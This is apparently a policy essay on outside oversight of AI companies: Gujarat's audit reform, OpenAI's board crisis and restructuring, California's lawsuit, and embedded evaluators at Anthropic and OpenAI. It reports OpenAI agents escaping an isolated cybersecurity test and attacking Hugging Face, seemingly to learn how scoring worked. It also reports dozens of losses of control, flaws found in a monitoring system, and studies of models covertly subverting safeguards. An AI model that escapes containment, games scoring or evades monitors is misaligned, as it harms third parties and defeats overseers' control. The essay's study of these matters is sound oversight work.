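The regulator's leaders approved the audit reform in 2012, but they also needed permission from the court that had created the scheme, which they didn't get until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre to which the experiment's authors belong. The new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's announcement at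 the time, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

By 2019 nobody was repeating the measurements at the plants. 3ie found that officials were still reading through the audit reports themselves instead of hiring academics to go back and check. The officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been responsible. Gujarat had changed how plants got their auditors but dropped the repeat measurements that could show whether the auditors had become honest.

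The scheme still seems to have had problems. In a sample of cases, the CAG, India's national audit office, found that all the noise measurements had been taken in the daytime. The regulator had not raised such failures with the auditors, and the CAG concluded that the court's orders "were not being followed prudently". The state government replied in January 2022 that it would consider making the audit reports public.

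Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform but did not adopt it. India has since introduced national rules under which outside auditors supplement the pollution authorities' work (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). These rules also assign auditors at random, according to SCC Online, an Indian legal publication.

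### How far the lesson reaches

An auditor's independence depends on who selects her, who pays her and whether anyone repeats her work. A client that selects and pays its auditor can reward a favourable report without asking for one. If nobody repeats the work, an auditor can also cut corners for her own benefit. Gujarat's original safeguards threatened dishonest auditors with serious penalties, but they did little good because hardly anyone was checking for dishonesty. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly. The same questions about selection, payment and repeat checks apply to embedded evaluators at AI companies.

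Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier systems and few outsiders are qualified to examine them. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books is costly. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but recent American history suggests that this incentive isn't enough without oversight.

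Rechecking AI audits is a bigger difficulty. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their readings with each other and with the legal limit. Measuring pollution doesn't always require an auditor, either. J-PAL describes a market in emissions permits in Surat that relied on sensors sending live readings from factory chimneys. Plants in that market cut their pollution by 20 to 30 per cent relative to plants under the old rules.

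A second team could check a few facts about AI systems in a similar way, such as a model's score on a fixed test or the amount of computing power used to train it, if the company gave the team the same model and records. But many of the most important properties have no legal limit and no agreed way to measure them. Two competent, careful and honest evaluators could disagree, for example, about whether a model has a secret loyalty. Paying one of them for agreeing with the other would then reward her for guessing her colleague's opinion.

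Independent selection and payment may matter even more when a question is open to judgement, because a company can get a favourable answer without anyone lying, just by picking an evaluator who already leans its way. Backchecks could not expose this bias the way they exposed false reports in Gujarat. A second team could still check how the evaluator reached her conclusion, including which version of the model she tested, what the company let her see and whether the company changed her report.

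## OpenAI's board, its staff and the coalition over its restructuring

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who could report a violation but relied on the regulator to punish it, OpenAI's board could impose a sanction itself. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. A year later OpenAI announced a plan to end the board's control of the business. Nonprofits, former employees and academics opposed the plan, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the company preserve part of the board's control.

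### The board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, observes that the other leading AI companies also claim to benefit humanity. OpenAI, however, had a board that could dismiss the executives and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat.

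The board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The others were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November these four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

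On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff published a letter calling on the board to reinstate both men and then resign. The signatories warned that they might otherwise follow the two to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to every employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, a May 2024 article in Transformer, gives the share as 95 per cent. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

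### Why the staff prevailed

The board was in the position of a medieval ruler whose traders all threatened to leave together. It had the legal right to keep Altman out, but OpenAI could have done very little commercial or charitable work without its researchers.

Microsoft's offer made it easier for OpenAI's staff to leave, much as Aardenburg had given foreign merchants somewhere to trade while they boycotted Bruges. Microsoft already supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, so the staff could probably have resumed much of their work at Microsoft.

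The letter also solved most of the coordination problem. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, an employee knew she would not be acting alone, but she might worry about being one of the few who hadn't signed if Altman came back. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what the staff believed than the first few hundred.

The staff also had a common financial interest. Many employees held equity, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and each employee's shares would also have lost much of their value if enough colleagues had left. This shared risk makes the signatories more like one of Tilly's trust networks than most groups of employees are.

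The four directors had no such support, and they seem not to have expected to need it. In an October 2025 deposition for a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival company, Sutskever said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. The directors gave no examples, which left the staff with no common standard for judging Altman's conduct. The citizens in Weingast's model at least know what the ruler has done, even if they disagree about whether it was a violation.

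### Correction or rescue

The letter can be read as the staff correcting the board. Four people had removed the head of a large company and would not say why, so the staff held them to account, as a board is supposed to do with a chief executive. The behaviour of Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's long-term safety research, supports this reading. According to Transformer, he appears not to have signed the letter, but he did call on the board to resign. Loyalty to Altman seems unlikely to explain his view of the board, since he left six months later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

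The less generous reading is that employees with shares to sell restored the person the board was meant to restrain. The staff's demands fit this reading better. Employees who mainly wanted an explanation could have made that their condition for staying, but the signatories demanded that Altman return and the directors resign.

Later disclosures gave the board's decision more support than it had at the time. In May 2024, Transformer cited reports that Altman had led one director to believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever's deposition revealed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. When Musk's case went to trial in 2026, several witnesses described Altman as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*. But the deposition also weakened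 the case against Altman, because Sutskever said that most of his evidence came from one colleague, chief technology officer Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

An outside investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, which makes the conclusion less reassuring.

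This evidence doesn't settle which motive mattered more, and many of the signatories probably had both. Besides Leike, Transformer names Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe as employees who appear not to have signed. All four had left by mid-May 2024. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, and Kokotajlo said he gave up equity to remain free to criticise the company. The four were among eight people known for their safety concerns who left in those months. The staff had shown that it would back Altman against the board, and some of the people most likely to side with the board in another dispute had left.

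### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition opposed to the plan, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

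OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to at least acquiesce to its restructuring. Its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such corporations, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in that state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan leaked, according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California seems to have started earlier. In California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his investigation had begun a year and a half before October 2025.

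Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked Bonta in January 2024 to examine whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect its charitable assets. Later that month Not For Private Gain published an open letter to both attorneys general. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and prominent academics.

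On 5 May OpenAI withdrew the part of its plan that critics disliked most and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition rested on serious misconceptions.

Relations worsened as the negotiations continued. Musk's lawsuit allowed OpenAI to demand documents from outsiders, and it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena. It covered his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics.

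It was reasonable to ask Encode about Musk, since Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to stop the restructuring. The brief is a much weaker justification for demanding messages about California's AI legislation. A small nonprofit also has to find a lawyer to answer a subpoena, whatever its merits. OpenAI could impose this burden on its critics, who had no comparable power over it.

### The terms of October 2025

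The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed in late October 2025 not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. California set out its conditions in a contract with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware announced very similar conditions. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The comparison below takes its account of the earlier arrangements mainly from Not For Private Gain.

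| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit controls the business directly | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The foundation alone |
| Who decides on safety | The nonprofit's board | The company | A committee of the foundation's board, which can halt a release |
| What the nonprofit holds | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, and all profits above a cap | Reportedly about $30 billion in equity, or 9–19% | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
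| What the attorneys general can enforce | The nonprofit's duties, which cover the whole business | Almost nothing about the business | The foundation's duties and the agreed conditions |

The foundation's power over directors has limits. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation keeps its power only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. The foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to certain changes in the company's charter. The notice would give him time to go to court, though the memorandum does not give him a veto.

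The safety terms are stronger. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information its members regularly receive.

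The committee was less independent when OpenAI created it in May 2024. Altman was then a member, but he had left by the time Kolter became chair that September, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. Not For Private Gain also regretted that the duty to put the mission first didn't explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

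It is difficult to tell whether the foundation got a fair price. Its stake is worth more than four times the $30 billion under discussion in January 2025, but much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation. In return, the foundation gave up its right to all profits above the cap. OpenAI never disclosed the details of the cap, so outsiders can't calculate what that right was worth. Jennings did hire an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal. The warrant entitles the foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though its committee is supposed to be able to stop a release.

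The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI. Under the old structure, it could have chosen not to sell AGI because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it, but that exclusion has ended.

The attorneys general gained more routine contact with the company. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to meet them every quarter. The state can hire experts to review major transactions at the foundation's expense. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

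### How much the coalition caused

The Delaware Department of Justice attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement also credited discussions with the attorneys general, but mentioned what the company had heard from civic leaders as well. Neither account is disinterested, since elected officials like to take credit for concessions and a company might rather be seen listening to the public than yielding to a prosecutor.

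The timing suggests that the attorneys general had more influence on the change of plan than the petition and open letter of April 2025, because both of their reviews had begun at least six months earlier. They also had their own reason to resist the original plan, which would have ended nearly all of their authority over the business.

OpenAI had a strong incentive to settle. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had promised $40 billion, but half of it depended on the restructuring. According to Obsolete, Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring. Microsoft agreed to it in return for a stake worth $135 billion and changes to its partnership with OpenAI.

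Musk's influence is harder to isolate. He was suing OpenAI, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for control of it. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. If so, the foundation's power to appoint directors may have been something OpenAI's leaders wanted anyway.

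The coalition probably still made some difference. Bonta's investigation appears to have begun within a few months of Public Citizen's letter, though he might have opened it regardless. Former employees and specialist lawyers could explain to state officials what the old structure promised and what the new one would remove. Not For Private Gain found that the final terms addressed many, though far from all, of the concerns in its May 2025 letter. This doesn't prove that letter led to those terms, because the attorneys general had their own lawyers and may have had the same concerns.

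Most plausibly, the attorneys general forced OpenAI to negotiate, while the coalition influenced what the attorneys general asked for and made it harder for them to accept a weak deal. The coalition had almost no leverage of its own because OpenAI did not depend on its members for labour, money or permission. The coalition therefore had to work through someone who could block the restructuring. It failed to save the profit cap and the nonprofit's authority over AGI, which mattered a great deal to investors.

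### The same people on both boards

Many critics think the new structure changed very little. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 comes closest to a counterexample, but three of the four directors responsible lost their seats over it.

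When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so these directors have to appoint and supervise themselves. The attorneys general required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, filled that place on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the deal, calls his appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. That seems a little harsh on the choice of Christiano, since Not For Private Gain had asked for an independent director with relevant expertise. But the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, still sit on both boards and can outvote Christiano and Kolter on everything.

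Documents from Musk's lawsuit have added to the doubts about the directors' independence. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman had more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. These holdings give several people who are supposed to supervise the company a financial interest in whom it buys from, though they don't show that any particular contract was bad for OpenAI.

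The scorecard overstates one of its complaints when it says that the memorandum requires the foundation to give the safety committee adequate staff and resources. No clause in the memorandum requires this. Not For Private Gain had asked for full-time staff because part-time directors could hardly oversee a company with thousands of employees. The fault lies in the terms that California accepted, since OpenAI could comply with every clause and still leave the committee too weak to do its job.

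The terms also largely preserve the balance of power from November 2023. If the foundation replaced the company's directors and the new directors dismissed the chief executive, they would still need the staff to stay. A committee that only delays a model's release is in a better position, because few employees are likely to resign over that.

### The courts in 2026

Musk's suit could have undone the restructuring. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, and OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion. The three-week trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge and an advisory jury had to decide whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it.

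On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. It also shows the risk of relying on a private litigant, who may lose by missing a deadline, whatever the public's interest in the case.

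Musk said he would appeal, but by August he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis. The court had not yet granted his request for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, and other claims were still pending. These were mainly about competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft had shut out rivals such as Musk's own company. OpenAI's counterclaims against him were also pending. The judge doubted the competition claims because rivalry in the industry was so fierce. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case.

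On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents had escaped control. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards despite knowing the models were dangerous, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

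Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

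The complaint also raises doubts about how much information the state gets under the 2025 terms. The memorandum promised Bonta's office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations at regular meetings. A year later, his office accused the company of answering subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

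## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic showed a few outside researchers considerably more than California's attorney general says he got from OpenAI with subpoenas. Most of these researchers work for small organisations that specialise in testing AI systems. The companies chose whom to admit and kept some control over what they could see and publish. One evaluator estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluator found most informative.

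### Pilots that were not audits

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrected some people's belief that METR officially oversaw the leading companies and would warn the public of anything alarming. METR had tried out informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others before they released models, and the companies had given it some non-public access and free computing credits. But it had no formal arrangements or guaranteed access.

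Even in 2026, a company could control what METR published. That June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results.

In July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents had escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

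METR published the findings on 26 August, giving the public an outside account within seven weeks of the attack. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring worked. The three investigators could not read all that material, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They could only partly check the resulting account, and Greenblatt later wrote that the AI agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

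A second, overlapping project at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and couldn't take their OpenAI devices off the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal on their own that it had done so. The company said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

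### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic expected the evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about the models and talk directly to employees, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. The evaluators could then verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

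On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI describes its commitment as accepting independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This promise is weaker than Altman's because a company can have its controls assessed without letting the assessors see what an employee sees.

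The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. This is a real difficulty, since a fact about how a company trains its models can be both valuable to competitors and necessary for judging how dangerous the models are.

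### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason and after internal approval.

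METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. In return, the six METR employees accept confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but presumably also stops the team from asking most of their colleagues for a second opinion.

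METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of access.

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information. They can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
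- The third tier adds employee-like access to similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic decides which tier an evaluator gets. It said that after the current review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish, which gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic while writing the review.

The largest financial commitment is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work, though Anthropic says pooled or government money should fund it in the long term.

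Accenture was already a major business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture also agreed to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, available to tens of thousands of its developers, which Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment. Accenture knows a lot about how businesses use AI and may still do careful work, but it has an obvious reason to be lenient, because a harsh report on Claude could hurt a product it uses and sells. In October Anthropic said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

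### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the same day that California sued it. Each agreement covers a different question.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with models, periods and questions agreed in advance |
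| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results | METR sets its own priorities within this run; the scope of a second project on monitoring is still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's safety tests after training | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
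| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns |

Apollo's task is set out in the most detail. It will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. One well-documented incident could disprove the claim about internal use, but proving it would be much harder because Apollo will see only an agreed part of the record.

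According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to, and Apollo must send any follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information from them, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

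Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, which is a formal confirmation. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the report, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The rule should keep gossip out of the reports, but Apollo could alert OpenAI by asking for an attestation that one of a short list of employees has revealed something awkward.

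OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the evaluators and tried to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence. It will provide some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and copies of models saved at different stages of training. It calls the agreements a first phase and expects more embedded work.

Critics think this falls well short of employee-level access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the projects are short and the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's project extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader.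 Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate.

The critics are right about access, because someone who can read only approved documents and talk only to approved colleagues does not have employee-level access in any ordinary sense. It is less certain that Altman has broken his promise, because later phases could be broader. Calvin and Mowshowitz both think the projects are worth doing if OpenAI treats them as a start. Within the limits of its project, METR can also decide what to look for and change direction as it learns more.

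### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei made his pledge. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly accelerated the development of their successors. The study was separate from the embedded team that Anthropic announced in October, and Anthropic had much broader redaction rights over the study.

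METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, internal surveys and records of how much Anthropic used its own AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR describing this access as unprecedented. But the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

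The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. METR compared how quickly this number rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times given in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model. It is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR needed inside access to include the unreleased models.

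The confidence interval understates how uncertain the result is. When METR analysed the data in different ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The lowest would mean almost no acceleration. METR also got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. This may be because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

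METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Some members of the team disagreed. The tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. But METR may have underestimated the speedup from further automation.

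AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR was confident that the company's computing power for training had not started growing faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

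METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion. It had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more detailed information.

### The public report and the private one

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been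 more informative than "less than two".

The public statement made the acceleration look smaller and more certain than Anthropic's own figures did, though it wasn't false. Someone who read only the public report could not have noticed the difference. It also affects how Anthropic's safety rules apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

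### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material. Its public report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

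Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining what drove the acceleration could give others a roadmap and increase the risks that worried METR.

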